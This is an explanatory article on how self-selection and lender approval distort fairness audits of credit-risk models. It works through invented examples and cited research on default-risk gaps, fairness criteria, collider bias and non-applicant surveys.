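# Selection bias in loan-applicant data and fairness audits of credit risk

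## The path from the population to a repaid loan, and what a fairness audit measures

A fairness audit of a credit model checks whether the model's scores, errors, decisions or prices differ between groups, such as women and men. The data usually come from people who applied for a loan, and the repayment records come only from people who got one. Neither group is a random sample of the population. Someone without savings may expect a refusal and never apply, and lenders reject many applicants. A figure that is correct for the people in the data can therefore be wrong for the people an auditor wants to know about, an error statisticians call selection bias.

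The main figure here is the gap in default risk between two groups, where default risk is the probability that a person would fail to repay a stated loan within a stated time. The gap among applicants can be narrower or wider than the gap among everyone, depending on who does not apply. It can be narrower, for example, if the riskiest people in one group are less likely to apply than the riskiest people in the other. A wide gap is not by itself evidence that a lender discriminates or that its model is unfair, and a narrow gap does not rule out either.

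### From adult to borrower

Dana, an imaginary woman, rents a flat, has no savings and drives an old car. She is part of the adult population, and a bank where she has no account knows nothing about her. Then her car breaks down and she wants a $10,000 loan to replace it. She is now also one of the people who want credit, but the bank still knows nothing about her.

Dana decides whether to apply. Most adults do not apply for credit in a given year. In the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), a report on a national survey, 33% of adults had applied for any type of credit. Many of the rest presumably did not need a loan, but some were in Dana's position. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses the term discouraged borrowers for people who needed credit but did not apply because they expected a refusal. Their share reached 8.5% in early 2025, according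 to Tanzi (2025) in *Americans see growing risk they'll get turned down for loans*. EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward* (2025) gives figures of 6.6% for October 2024 and 8% for a year later. Mortgage records also leave out people who never applied. Richardson (2026), in *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*, counted 13.5 million US mortgage applications in 2025 and argued that would-be buyers who can see they cannot afford a loan are increasingly not applying, which shifts the applicant pool toward people who already have money. This is a plausible inference by an advocacy group's researcher, since application records cannot show who is missing from them.

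If Dana does apply, the bank sees her income, her debts, her credit history and the loan she asks for. A third of the applicants in the Federal Reserve survey reported being denied or offered less than they requested. The rejection rate in the New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026) was only 16.1% in June 2026, down from 23.1% a year earlier. The two surveys probably differ partly because the first counts partial offers. If the bank refuses Dana, or she turns down its offer because the rate is too high, its file has her details but no record of repayment. The bank learns whether she repays only if she takes the loan and enough time passes.

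*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) reports figures for these later stages at one lender, Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The sample has 7,414 personal-loan applications from people new to the bank. Of these, 44.9% ended in a funded loan, meaning that the bank approved and the applicant accepted, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. More than half of the applicants therefore have no repayment record, and the sample gives the bank only about 67 defaults to learn from, out of about 3,300 loans.

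### Two kinds of selection

Self-selection is Dana's own decision whether to apply. Approval selection is the bank's choice of which applicants to fund. Because rejected applicants get no loan, the bank can't observe whether they would have repaid it, which machine-learning researchers call the selective labels problem. The bank still has a rejected applicant's details, so a statistician can compare her with similar people who got loans. For people who never applied, the bank has neither details nor a repayment outcome.

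Approval selection is the better-known of the two. Lenders often fit a model on accepted applicants and then use it on all applicants, a mismatch that *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes for credit scoring. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) use the term reference population for the people in whom an auditor would ideally measure fairness. They argue that it should include at least everyone on whom the lender uses the model, and sometimes other people too. In their hiring example, a firm to which women know not to apply can look impartial to an auditor who checks only its applicants. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) give an extreme case from insurance in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper by staff of the French financial supervisor. A company that accepts only men could list equal prices for men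 and women even though no woman would ever pay them.

Coston and colleagues used a partly simulated test to measure how much approval selection distorts an audit. They fitted models of funding and default to a fifth of the Australian applicants, used those models to generate a decision and an outcome for each applicant, and then compared predicted risk between people from disadvantaged regions and everyone else. Across the methods they tried, the disparity was smaller among funded applicants than among all applicants. The simulated outcomes of rejected applicants come from a model of funded applicants, so the real distortion could differ if the bank rejected people for reasons missing from its records. The test also doesn't cover people who never applied, which would include Dana if she stayed at home.

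An auditor also cannot rule out self-selection by looking at application rates. Two groups can apply at the same rate even though the applicants from one may be its safer members while those from the other are a cross-section of their group. According to the Federal Reserve, Black and Hispanic adults applied for credit at rates similar to those of White and Asian adults, yet 54% of Black applicants reported a denial or a smaller offer, more than twice the rate for White applicants.

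### Three families of fairness measure

A credit score ranks people by predicted default risk, and a lender typically approves those on the right side of a cut-off. Nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, so lenders build the score to predict default within a fixed period instead. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) point out in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that a lender may have to defend this choice. The groups in an audit are usually protected groups, which the law shields from discrimination. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex and marital status, among others. The rules under that Act mostly forbid lenders outside the mortgage market from asking about race or sex, so an auditor may have to estimate them. The US consumer-finance regulator, for example, has estimated race from surnames and places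 of residence.

With groups and outcomes in hand, an auditor can ask for three kinds of equality:

- Equal approval rates (also independence, or demographic parity): the bank approves the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates (separation, or equalised odds): among people who would repay, the bank approves the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would default.
- Calibration (closely related to sufficiency): a prediction has the same meaning in each group, so that people with a predicted risk of 10% default 10% of the time. For a yes-or-no decision the counterpart is that approved applicants default at the same rate in both groups, and so would rejected ones.

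Chhun and colleagues work through an example with 200 loan applicants, split evenly into two groups. In group A, 80 would repay and 20 would default. In group B, 50 would repay and 50 would default. The table shows the results, as percentages with group A first, when the bank enforces each kind of equality in turn.

| What the bank equalises | Approved | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would default | Default rate of the approved | Default rate of the rejected |
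|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 60 / 60 | 75 / 100 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 17 | 50 / 100 |
| Error rates | 74 / 50 | 90 / 90 | 10 / 10 | 3 / 10 | 69 / 90 |
| Reliability of decisions (calibration) | 80 / 40 | 95 / 76 | 20 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 80 / 80 |

(The 100 in the first row follows from the paper's own counts, though its text has 80. Readers who go to the literature should also watch the term "false positive": for Chhun and colleagues it is a loan to someone who defaults, for Kumar and colleagues a refusal of someone qualified.)

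An auditor can compare approval rates using only the applications and the decisions. Comparing error rates requires the repayment behaviour of every applicant, including those who never got a loan. For calibration, the auditor can observe whether approved borrowers repaid but can only estimate whether rejected applicants would have.

Each row of the table achieves one equality and misses the other two, and a better model would not in general cure this. Let *p* be the share of a group that would default, *t* the share of its repayers that the bank approves, and *f* the share of its defaulters that the bank approves. Among approved people, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is then

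(*f* / *t*) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

If error rates match, *f* / *t* is the same in both groups, so the ratio of defaulters to repayers must differ wherever *p* differs. In the second row, *f* / *t* is 1/9. Group A, with a *p* of 20%, has 2 defaulters to 72 repayers, and group B, with a *p* of 50%, has 5 to 45. Chhun and colleagues state the general result that no model can satisfy any two of the three criteria when default rates differ between groups. Strictly, there are exceptions. A model that never errs, which no lender has, satisfies both equal error rates and calibration. A lottery that ignores risk satisfies both equal approval rates and equal error rates, but no lender would want to use one.

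### Two things that "disparity" can mean

The gap in default risk is 30 percentage points in every row of the table, because every row describes the same 200 people, but the gap in errors varies. Among people who would repay, the approval rate is 25 points lower in group A in the first row, the same for both groups in the second and 19 points lower in group B in the third. So when an auditor reports "a disparity", it matters whether they mean the gap in default risk, which is a fact about the two groups and the loan, or the gap in errors, which is about how a decision rule treats them.

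An error in the first can still cause an error in the second. Suppose the bank follows the calibrated rule in the third row and an auditor has only its repayment records. Approved borrowers default at 5% in both groups, so the records show no gap. If the auditor assumed the same was true of applicants, they would wrongly conclude that the groups are equally risky, that all three equalities can be achieved together, and that approval rates of 80% and 40% have no basis in risk.

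Self-selection can distort an audit in a similar way even when the auditor knows how every applicant would repay. Suppose group B also included people like Dana, who wanted the loan but didn't apply, and that this raised the share who would default from 50% to 60%, while group A stayed the same. Suppose also that the bank's rule stayed calibrated, with default rates still at 5% among the approved and 80% among the rejected. It would then approve about 27% of the enlarged group B, and 63% of its members who would repay, down from 76%. The gap between the groups would be 40 points instead of 30 in default risk, and 32 points instead of 19 in approvals among good borrowers. An audit of applicants alone would understate both gaps, though it would overstate them if the people who stayed away were safer than those who applied.

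We can't tell from any of these numbers alone whether anyone did wrong. Chhun and colleagues distinguish between disparity, bias and discrimination. A disparity is a systematic difference across groups in what a model produces or how well it performs. A bias is a disparity that departs from a stated standard, such as equal accuracy. Discrimination is a bias that is unacceptable given the context, the harm and the law. The 54% denial figure for Black applicants is part of a disparity. The Federal Reserve reports that the difference remains after controlling for characteristics such as income and age, which is some evidence of bias, but people of the same age and income can still differ in default risk. A finding of discrimination requires a further judgement, which can change with the law even when the data are the same. In April 2025, a US executive order pushed federal agencies to abandon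 "disparate impact", the doctrine under which a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful because of its effects.

### The gap in three populations

The gap for a population *S* and a stated loan is the share of group B in *S* who would default on that loan, minus the share of group A in *S* who would. Three choices of *S* matter for an audit.

The gap among all adults includes people who do not want to borrow, and it describes how default risk is spread across society. The gap among people who want credit excludes those with no wish to borrow but still includes discouraged borrowers, so Dana counts whether or not she applies. The gap among applicants includes her only if she applies. Even this narrowest gap includes rejected applicants, so it differs from the gap calculated directly from repayment records, which covers only borrowers.

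Outside that last group, default is hypothetical. A rejected application cannot default, as Coston and colleagues note, so the outcome they study is what would have happened had the bank funded it. That outcome depends on the terms of the hypothetical loan. By Richardson's figures, a $400,000 mortgage costs about $1,690 a month at 3% interest and about $2,660 at 7%, and a household that can afford the first may well miss payments on the second. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that a lender that sets discriminatory interest rates can raise one group's defaults, and its records will then show a gap in risk that it partly created. The size of a gap is therefore undefined until someone specifies the amount, the rate, the length of the loan and the period over which to count defaults. Dana might repay $10,000 at 8% but default at 25%, in which case whether she adds to her group's default rate depends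 on which loan the auditor assumes.

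## How self-selection changes a measured gap in default risk

In a hypothetical population, people with assets would default on a loan with fixed terms 5% of the time, and people without assets 20% of the time, in either group. In group A, 80% of people have assets, so the group's default risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. In group B, which includes Dana, 50% have assets, so the risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. The difference in assets accounts for the entire population gap of 4.5 percentage points.

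Now suppose that 90% of people with assets apply for the loan but only 10% of people without assets do. (These rates are invented; the next section covers surveys of real ones.) Of 10,000 people in group A, 7,200 with assets and 200 without apply, and 400 of these 7,400 applicants (5.4%) would default. Of 10,000 people in group B, 4,500 with assets and 500 without apply, and 325 of these 5,000 applicants (6.5%) would default. An auditor who studies only applicants will measure a gap of about 1.1 points, roughly a quarter of the gap between the full groups.

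This happens even if the bank funds every applicant and the auditor sees every repayment, so approval selection does not cause it. Most applicants in both groups have assets (97% in group A and 90% in group B), and people with assets have the same default risk in both groups.

### When the measured gap is too small and when it is too large

For any group, let *s* be the share that applies, r1 the default risk of its applicants and r0 the default risk of everyone else in it. The risk of the whole group is the weighted average

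r = *s* × r1 + (1 − *s*) × r0,

and subtracting this from r1 gives

r1 − r = (1 − *s*)(r1 − r0).

So the applicants' risk differs from their group's risk by the share of the group that stays away, times the difference in risk between those who apply and those who don't. Doing this for group B and subtracting the same thing for group A gives the error in the gap:

applicant gap − population gap = (1 − sB)(rB1 − rB0) − (1 − sA)(rA1 − rA0).

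In the example, half of group B doesn't apply, and these people have a default risk of 18.5%, compared with 6.5% for those who do. Self-selection therefore makes group B look 6 percentage points safer than it is. In group A, only 26% don't apply, and their risk is 15.4%, compared with 5.4% for applicants, so group A looks 2.6 points safer than it is. As a result, the audit understates the gap in default risk between the two groups by 3.4 points.

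An audit of applicants understates the gap when self-selection lowers the measured risk of the riskier group more than that of the other group. This can happen because a larger share of the riskier group doesn't apply, because its non-applicants differ more in risk from its applicants, or both. The formula is plain arithmetic, but an auditor with only applicant data knows r1 and not r0, and would need outside data or assumptions to recover the 4.5 points. The same formula covers approval selection if *s* is the share of applicants whom the bank funds, and Coston and colleagues found an error in the same direction in that setting.

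Other patterns of application give quite different answers from the same population.

| Share applying, with assets / without | Risk of A's applicants | Risk of B's applicants | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in both groups | 8.0% | 12.5% | 4.5 points |
| 90% / 10% in both groups | 5.4% | 6.5% | 1.1 points |
| 60% / 10% in A, 30% / 50% in B | 5.6% | 14.4% | 8.8 points |
| 100% / 100% in A, 100% / 0% in B | 8.0% | 5.0% | −3.0 points |

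The third row could arise if people with assets in group B can borrow from relatives, while those without assets cannot borrow elsewhere and apply despite their low odds of approval. Group A's applicants are then safer than group A as a whole, and group B's applicants are riskier than group B as a whole, so the audit measures nearly double the true gap. In the last row, everyone in group A applies, but nobody without assets in group B does. An auditor would conclude that group B is safer by 3 points, although it is actually riskier by 4.5 points.

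One might expect that when people without assets stay away at the same rate in both groups, the measured gap at least has to shrink. It doesn't. Suppose that 80% of group A and 95% of group B have no assets, and keep the application rates at 90% and 10%. The population risks are 17% and 19.25%, a gap of 2.25 points, but the applicants' risks are 9.6% and 15.2%, a gap of 5.6 points. When the two groups share the same pair of application rates, and assets are the only thing that makes them differ in risk, the error takes a simple form:

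applicant gap = population gap × (rate with assets × rate without assets) / (sA × sB).

The multiplier is 0.09 / (0.74 × 0.50), or about 0.24, in the original example, and 0.09 / (0.26 × 0.14), or about 2.5, in this one. When few people have assets, those who do make up much of the applicant pool, and group A has four times as many of them as group B. Self-selection by assets therefore tends to shrink the measured gap when both groups are mostly well off and exaggerate it when both are mostly poor.

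A low application rate changes a group's measured default risk only if the people who stay away differ in average risk from those who apply. If half of the people in group B who would otherwise have applied forget to, and forgetting is unrelated to assets, the default risk of group B's applicants stays at 6.5%.

### Applying as a collider

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects. In this example, one arrow runs from wealth to default, because savings help a borrower make payments in a bad month. Another runs from wealth to applying, because people without savings expect to be refused. A line joins group membership to wealth. There may also be an arrow from group membership to applying, if members of one group expect worse treatment.

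Whether a person applies then determines whether they appear in the data. Statisticians represent such a variable as a selection node in a causal graph. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025) gives an example from liver transplants: if older patients are less likely to complete the evaluation, and so to appear in the sample, the graph has an arrow from age to the selection node.

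A variable that two other variables both affect is a collider, and looking only at people with one value of it can create an association between its causes. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* that this is closely related to selection bias, because holding a variable fixed selects a subpopulation. Applying for a loan is a collider if wealth and group membership both affect it, and every audit of applicants holds it fixed.

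Collider bias can create a gap among applicants even when there is none in the population. Suppose that half of each group has assets, so both groups have a default risk of 12.5%. In group A, half of the people with assets apply, and so do half of those without. In group B, people without assets are afraid of being turned down, so only 10% of them apply, compared with 90% of those with assets. Half of each group applies, but the default risk is 12.5% among group A's applicants and 6.5% among group B's. Belonging to group B is associated with having assets among applicants, but not in the population.

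Collider bias can also hide a real disparity. Xu and colleagues describe a model that predicts salaries from race, education and suburb. In their example, all six people are highly educated, and the model predicts a salary above $50,000 for two of the three white people and one of the three Black people. Yet an auditor who compares people from the same suburb finds no difference, because everyone in suburb A gets the higher prediction and everyone in suburb B gets the lower one. They treat suburb as a collider that should not be in a salary model. Someone who thought suburb influenced pay would draw the causal diagram differently and might defend the comparison, so the diagram has to be based on knowledge of the setting and not on the data alone.

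Lenders also influence who applies. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that creditors target some people with offers, and that discrimination can occur in screening before anyone applies. In the diagram, this is another arrow from group membership to applying. The arithmetic is the same whether Dana doesn't apply because she expects a refusal or because nobody sent her an offer.

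### Which fairness measures carry over to non-applicants

How badly self-selection distorts the other figures in an audit depends on whether the bank has a record of whatever kept people away.

If the bank in the original example records assets, it predicts a risk of 5% for people with assets and 20% for people without, and approves anyone whose predicted risk is below 10%. The table compares the applicants with the whole population, assuming the bank would use the same rule for everyone else if they applied. Figures are percentages, with group A first.

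| | Applicants | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Default risk | 5.4 / 6.5 | 8 / 12.5 |
| Approved | 97 / 90 | 80 / 50 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 98 / 91 | 83 / 54 |
| Approved among those who would default | 90 / 69 | 50 / 20 |
| Default rate at a predicted risk of 5% | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Default rate at a predicted risk of 20% | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |

Only calibration, in the last two rows, carries over from applicants to the population. The difference in approval rates is 7 points among applicants and 30 in the population. Among people who would repay, it is 6 points for applicants and 28 for the population. If the bank has no record of assets, calibration does not carry over either. A bank that knew only each applicant's group would predict default rates of 5.4% for group A and 6.5% for group B. Those predictions are perfectly calibrated among applicants, but the true rates outside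 the applicant pool are 8% and 12.5%.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. (A disaggregated evaluation compares a model's performance group by group.) A model that learns from a selected sample remains correct for everyone if, once the model's inputs are known, being in the sample gives no further information about the outcome. If Dana's file includes her assets, also knowing that she didn't apply doesn't help predict whether she would default. If the file leaves out her assets, not applying suggests that she probably has no savings, and so that her risk is higher than her file indicates.

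The paper then determines which measures still hold under each kind of selection. It assumes the best possible model, fitted with unlimited data and with group membership among its inputs. It also distinguishes calibration from sufficiency, a weaker property that requires only that a given score mean the same risk in each group, even if that risk differs from the score.

- If selection depends on recorded features, on group membership or on both, the model stays calibrated and sufficient in the full population.
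- If selection depends only on the outcome, the model stays sufficient but loses calibration. Its scores are off by the same amount for both groups.
- If selection depends on the outcome together with recorded features or group membership, neither property is guaranteed.

An optimal model guarantees equal error rates in the full population only if would-be defaulters have the same distribution of recorded features in both groups, would-be repayers do too, and neither selection nor the model depends on group. When selection depends on recorded features or group, a model that doesn't use group stays calibrated only if people with the same recorded features have the same default risk in both groups.

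Unrecorded wealth affects both whether people apply for a loan and whether they default. Among people with identical files, those who would default are therefore less likely to apply, much as if the decision to apply depended on the future outcome itself. If the groups also differ in wealth, or in how strongly wealth affects the decision to apply, the case usually falls under the last item on the list.

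A theorem in *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the error when selection into the data depends only on outcome and group. The odds of default in the data then equal the true odds times a constant for each group. That constant is the probability that a would-be defaulter gets into the data, divided by the probability that a would-be repayer does. Suppose would-be defaulters and would-be repayers are equally likely to apply in group A, but in group B would-be defaulters are half as likely to apply as would-be repayers. A score of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) then means a true risk of 10% in group A and 18% (odds of 2 to 9) in group B. The theorem's assumption about selection is strong for loans, because recorded features such as income surely also affect whether people apply.

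Pfohl and colleagues checked some of their predictions in a simulation. They fitted models to 50,000 selected cases and tested them on 20,000 from the full population. In one version, people without the outcome had an 80% chance of entering the data, while people with it had a 50% chance in one group and 25% in the other. If the outcome is default, Favier and colleagues' rule implies that a score of 10% corresponds to a true risk of about 15% in the first group and 26% in the second. The simulated calibration curves failed as predicted. This confirms the mathematics, but a simulation can't show which kind of selection occurs in lending.

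Calibration outside the applicant pool also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the population appears in the data. In the last row of the table of application patterns, nobody in group B without assets applies. A bank that records assets would have to guess these people's risk from group A. In the example the guess would be right, because assets have the same effect in both groups, but the bank could not learn that from applicant data.

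### A group that faces a higher bar looks safer

A lender that discriminates against a group can make that group look safer. Suppose that a loan officer sees things about applicants that never enter the file, such as how steady their job seems. Among people with identical files, the default risk the officer sees is spread evenly between 0% and 20% in both groups, with an average of 10%. The officer approves applicants from group A if their risk is below 10%, but applicants from group B only if it is below 5%. Borrowers then default at a rate of 5% in group A and 2.5% in group B, so group B looks half as risky in the records.

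Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove a general version of this result. They test the common belief that an algorithm trained on the decisions of prejudiced people will share their prejudice. In their model, the more biased the decision-maker is against a group, the more favourable the algorithm's predictions for that group become, which they call bias reversal. Among applicants with the same file, those who were funded repay more on average than the whole set, because the officer picked the ones who looked better in person. A higher bar for group B widens this difference for group B and leaves group A's unchanged. As the bias grows, the algorithm therefore overstates group B's repayment by more, because the funded applicants it learns from are less representative of the group.

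Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on New York police data from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 350,000 searches of pedestrians. Prejudice affects selection in the opposite direction there, because officers biased against Black people search more of them on weaker suspicion, and those searches turn up contraband less often. Rambachan and Roth selectively deleted searches to create datasets with different degrees of bias. Models trained to predict contraband on the more biased datasets put fewer Black people in the riskier half.

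Bias reversal depends on three conditions: outcomes are visible only for the people the decision-maker selects, the decision-maker holds one group to a different standard, and the decision-maker uses information that the algorithm lacks. It also depends on what the algorithm predicts. A model trained to reproduce past approvals also reproduces the prejudice in them. So does a model that treats every rejected applicant as a defaulter, because a stricter standard for group B then adds false defaults to that group's record. Bias reversal can also fail to occur in a model that doesn't use group membership, unless the other inputs reveal it. The analysis also assumes that outcomes are recorded correctly, which may not hold if, say, a lender is quicker to declare a default for one group.

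In an audit, a small gap in default risk among borrowers, or a gap in favour of the disadvantaged group, may mean that the groups are equally risky. It could also arise because the lender rejected all but the safest members of group B. A wide gap is no better as evidence of discrimination, because in this model prejudice against the riskier group narrows the gap.

### How expected prejudice changes who applies

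Rambachan and Roth's lender chooses among the people who apply. If people in group B expect a stricter standard, some will stay away or go to a different bank, and that changes the data of even unprejudiced lenders. Longhofer and Peters (2003), in *Self-Selection and Discrimination in Credit Markets*, built an economic model of this with white and minority borrowers. The model starts with no gap by design, since both groups have the same distribution of repayment probabilities.

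A bank in the model wants to lend to anyone who is profitable on average. If it pays $1.08 for each dollar it lends and collects $1.20 from those who repay, it breaks even on people who repay 90% of the time. The bank can't see an applicant's probability of repaying, so it relies on a noisy signal, made up of things like assets and credit history, and interprets it using its experience with similar applicants. The same signal therefore implies a lower probability of repayment for a member of a group whose past applicants were riskier. The bank approves everyone whose signal exceeds a cut-off, and discrimination in the model means a higher cut-off for one group than for the other.

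People know their own chance of repaying, and applying takes time and money. They apply only if their chance of approval is greater than the cost of applying divided by what they would gain from the loan, so nobody below some level of creditworthiness applies. People are assumed to apply only if their chance of approval is better than even, which fits the high approval rates for US mortgages. Taken literally, though, this assumption implies that applying costs at least half of what the loan is worth to the borrower, which seems high.

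Now suppose some banks are prejudiced, meaning they dislike lending to minority borrowers and require better prospects from them. All minority applicants would avoid these banks if they could identify them, but doing so takes effort and the information is unreliable. Very creditworthy minority applicants don't bother, because either kind of bank will probably approve them. Less creditworthy ones have more to lose at a prejudiced bank, so they make the effort, and most of them reach an unprejudiced one.

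This example illustrates the effect with invented numbers (the paper itself works in symbols). In both groups, applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly from 60% to 100%, so the average default risk is 20%. White applicants choose banks at random, as do minority applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Minority applicants below 80% look for an unprejudiced bank, and four in five of them find one. Minority applicants then have an average default risk of 22.3% at the unprejudiced banks and 15.7% at the prejudiced ones. Although the two groups have the same distribution of risk overall, an auditor who examined the banks separately would find minority applicants about 2 points riskier than white applicants at the unprejudiced banks and about 4 points safer at the prejudiced ones.

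The unprejudiced banks learn from experience that minority applicants with a given signal default more often than white applicants with the same signal, so they set a higher cut-off for minority applicants. Economists call this statistical discrimination because it rests on beliefs about a group rather than dislike of it. The beliefs are accurate for the people who apply to these banks but false for the population as a whole.

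Prejudice also works in the opposite direction by lowering a minority applicant's chance of being approved by at least one bank, so some of the least creditworthy stop applying anywhere. If the lowest chance of repaying among minority applicants rises from 60% to 65% in the numbers above, their average default risk at unprejudiced banks falls to 19.5%, slightly below that of white applicants. Longhofer and Peters show that with strong enough prejudice, unprejudiced banks may discriminate against white applicants. Minority borrowers with weak signals would then default less often than white borrowers with the same signals, and those with strong signals would default more often.

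The model implies that tests for discrimination based on default rates can miss statistical discrimination. The economist Gary Becker had argued that a prejudiced lender's minority borrowers should default less than its white borrowers, because they had to meet a stricter standard. Longhofer and Peters agree about prejudiced lenders. But at a bank that discriminates statistically, minority borrowers default more than white borrowers with the same signals, so Becker's test would not detect the discrimination. Pooling all the lenders does not help either. Longhofer and Peters (1998), an earlier working paper with the same title, points out that minority borrowers default more at some banks and less at others, so the model gives no firm prediction for the market as a whole.

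This shows that such sorting is possible, but not how large its effect is in any real market. There is some evidence that applicant pools differ between lenders. In a 1998 study of Black-owned, Asian-owned and white-owned banks, Bostic and Canner found that differences in who applied explained most of the differences in denial rates.

### How a model shapes its own applicant pool

None of this requires prejudice. People respond to what they know about their chances, and those chances change when a lender changes its model. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies a firm that screens people with a classifier, a model that sorts them into pass and fail. Its running example is hiring, but it also lists loan approval as a use, and a lender that runs a quick online eligibility check before full underwriting closely matches the firm in the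 paper.

People who pass the screen take a costly but accurate test, and the firm accepts those who prove qualified. People don't know in advance whether they will pass the screen or the test, but the firm publishes each group's success rate, which is the share of those passing the screen who proved qualified. A person applies if their group's success rate is at least the cost of the test divided by the benefit of being accepted. If the test costs 70% of what acceptance is worth, everyone in groups with a success rate of 70% or more applies, and no one in the other groups does.

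By using a classifier with a separate adjustment for each group, a firm can provably keep away any group whose share of qualified people is below the cost, without changing its predictions for anyone else. A firm that cares only about accuracy among its applicants will often do this, because the easiest way to be accurate is to deal only with the people it can judge best. When every group's qualified share is below the cost, the most accurate classifier attracts exactly one group.

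The firm can exclude people even by dropping the screen. If everyone who applies goes through to the test, each group's success rate falls to its share of qualified people, and groups in which that share is below the cost of applying stop applying. An audit of applicants would then find equal pass rates at the screening stage, because the firm lets through 100% of every group that still applies.

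Horowitz and colleagues tried this on census data, with race as the group, and on bank marketing data, with occupation as the group. They simulated people's behaviour, and neither dataset concerns loan repayment. With the cost at 70%, an ordinary classifier on the census data correctly classified 85.2% of its applicants, and on average 3 of the 4 groups applied. A classifier that took self-selection into account correctly classified 91.1%, and on average 1.1 groups applied. The second classifier is clearly better by the usual standards, but largely because it discouraged people from applying.

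One proposed restraint requires the screen to pass the same share of every group's whole population, measured before anyone decides whether to apply. Its proponents argue that groups will then apply in order of how many qualified people they contain, so the firm can no longer choose which groups to favour, and a government could bring in a particular group by subsidising its costs. Equal pass rates alone don't guarantee this order. Suppose the screen passes 40% of each of two groups. If half of the first group is qualified but the screen judges it badly, its success rate might be only 50%, while a second group with 40% qualified could have a success rate of 100%. The argument works if the screen also recognises qualified people equally well in each group. The restraint also doesn't ensure that every group applies. In the census experiment, an average of only 0.6 groups applied under it, because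 in some runs none did.

People in real credit markets seldom see a success rate for their group, and they don't all react together, but they do hear from friends and relatives who were turned down. Suppose the bank in the original example declines everyone without assets, and word spreads until only people with assets apply. Applicants in both groups then default at 5%, and the bank approves them all. The measured gap is zero, although the gap in the population is still 4.5 points. If the bank later adopts a more lenient model and tests it on these applicants, the test will include nobody like Dana, who might well apply once she hears the rule has changed.

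## Surveys of people who do not apply for credit

Lenders have no files on people who never applied, but researchers can survey those people about whether they wanted a loan and why they didn't seek one. The answers supply some of the values in the formula for the error in a measured gap.

### Applying for a mortgage and getting one

A renter who hasn't bought a home may have been refused a mortgage or may never have applied for one. Charles and Hurst (2002), in *The Transition To Home Ownership And The Black-White Wealth Gap*, separated these cases by following Black and white renters over time and studying who applied and which applicants lenders accepted. Lenders were almost twice as likely to reject Black applicants as comparable white ones, even after Charles and Hurst accounted for household wealth and rough measures of credit history. But this difference in rejection rates explained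 little of the gap in how often the two groups moved from renting to owning. The main cause was that Black renters were less likely to apply.

A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 30% of white renters apply for a mortgage and lenders reject 10% of them, while 15% of Black renters apply and lenders reject 20%. Then 27% of white renters and 12% of Black renters get a mortgage, a difference of 15 points. If lenders rejected 10% of applicants in both groups, the share of Black renters who get one would rise only to 13.5%, because the acceptance rate would rise only from 80% to 90%. If 30% of both groups applied and rejection rates stayed the same, that share would rise to 24%.

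Charles and Hurst attribute the difference in applications mainly to income, family structure, and whether parents can and will help with a down payment. Part of the difference remains after they control for income, demographics and wealth, and they speculate that Black renters may expect to be refused. They studied home buying, so they did not measure whether the renters who did not apply would have defaulted more often. But income and help from parents plausibly affect repayment too.

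Later data support the point about parents. *Bootstraps are for Black Kids* (2023), which uses a long-running US panel of families, reports that a larger share of white than Black adult children had received parental money for education, for buying a home and for other purposes. Zip06's *How Your Parents Affect Your Chances of Buying a Home*, a press account of related research, reports that renters aged 20 to 49 who received money from their parents were 23% more likely to become owners within about two years, or about 13% after controlling for factors such as parental wealth. A lender may see a gift towards a down payment, but it can't see whether the parents would cover a missed payment later. Parental wealth can therefore affect both who applies and who defaults without appearing fully in the loan file.

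People also drop out after they start to apply. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, analysed more than 37 million US mortgage applications from 2018 to 2024, separating incomplete applications, withdrawals, denials and approved loans that the borrower turned down. Black borrowers were 41% more likely than white borrowers to have an incomplete application, after controls for the applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood. An audit that keeps only completed applications leaves out these applicants, even though the lender has at least part of a file on them.

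### How many people apply, and how many hold back

In 2025, 33% of US adults applied for credit, the smallest share since the Federal Reserve's household survey began asking about application outcomes in 2015. According to *Credit*, the survey report's chapter on borrowing, 61% of adults felt very confident that a card issuer would approve them, down from 65% in 2021. The racial gap in denials narrowed early in the pandemic but had returned to its 2018 size by 2025.

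The chapter doesn't give application rates, denial rates or discouragement by income. It does give figures on who holds a credit card and who borrows elsewhere, as percentages of all adults in 2025:

| | Has a credit card | Used a payday, pawn, auto title or tax refund loan | Used "buy now, pay later" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $25,000 | 46 | 13 | 18 |
| $25,000–$49,999 | 71 | 14 | 23 |
| $50,000–$99,999 | 88 | 6 | 18 |
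| $100,000 or more | 97 | 2 | 12 |
| White | 87 | 4 | 12 |
| Black | 68 | 15 | 29 |
| Hispanic | 72 | 11 | 26 |
| Asian | 90 | 3 | 11 |

Many people who are missing from a bank's applicant pool do borrow elsewhere. Someone who takes out a payday loan for car repairs instead of applying to a bank will appear in an audit of the payday lender but not in an audit of the bank, so the two audits could easily show different gaps between the same two groups.

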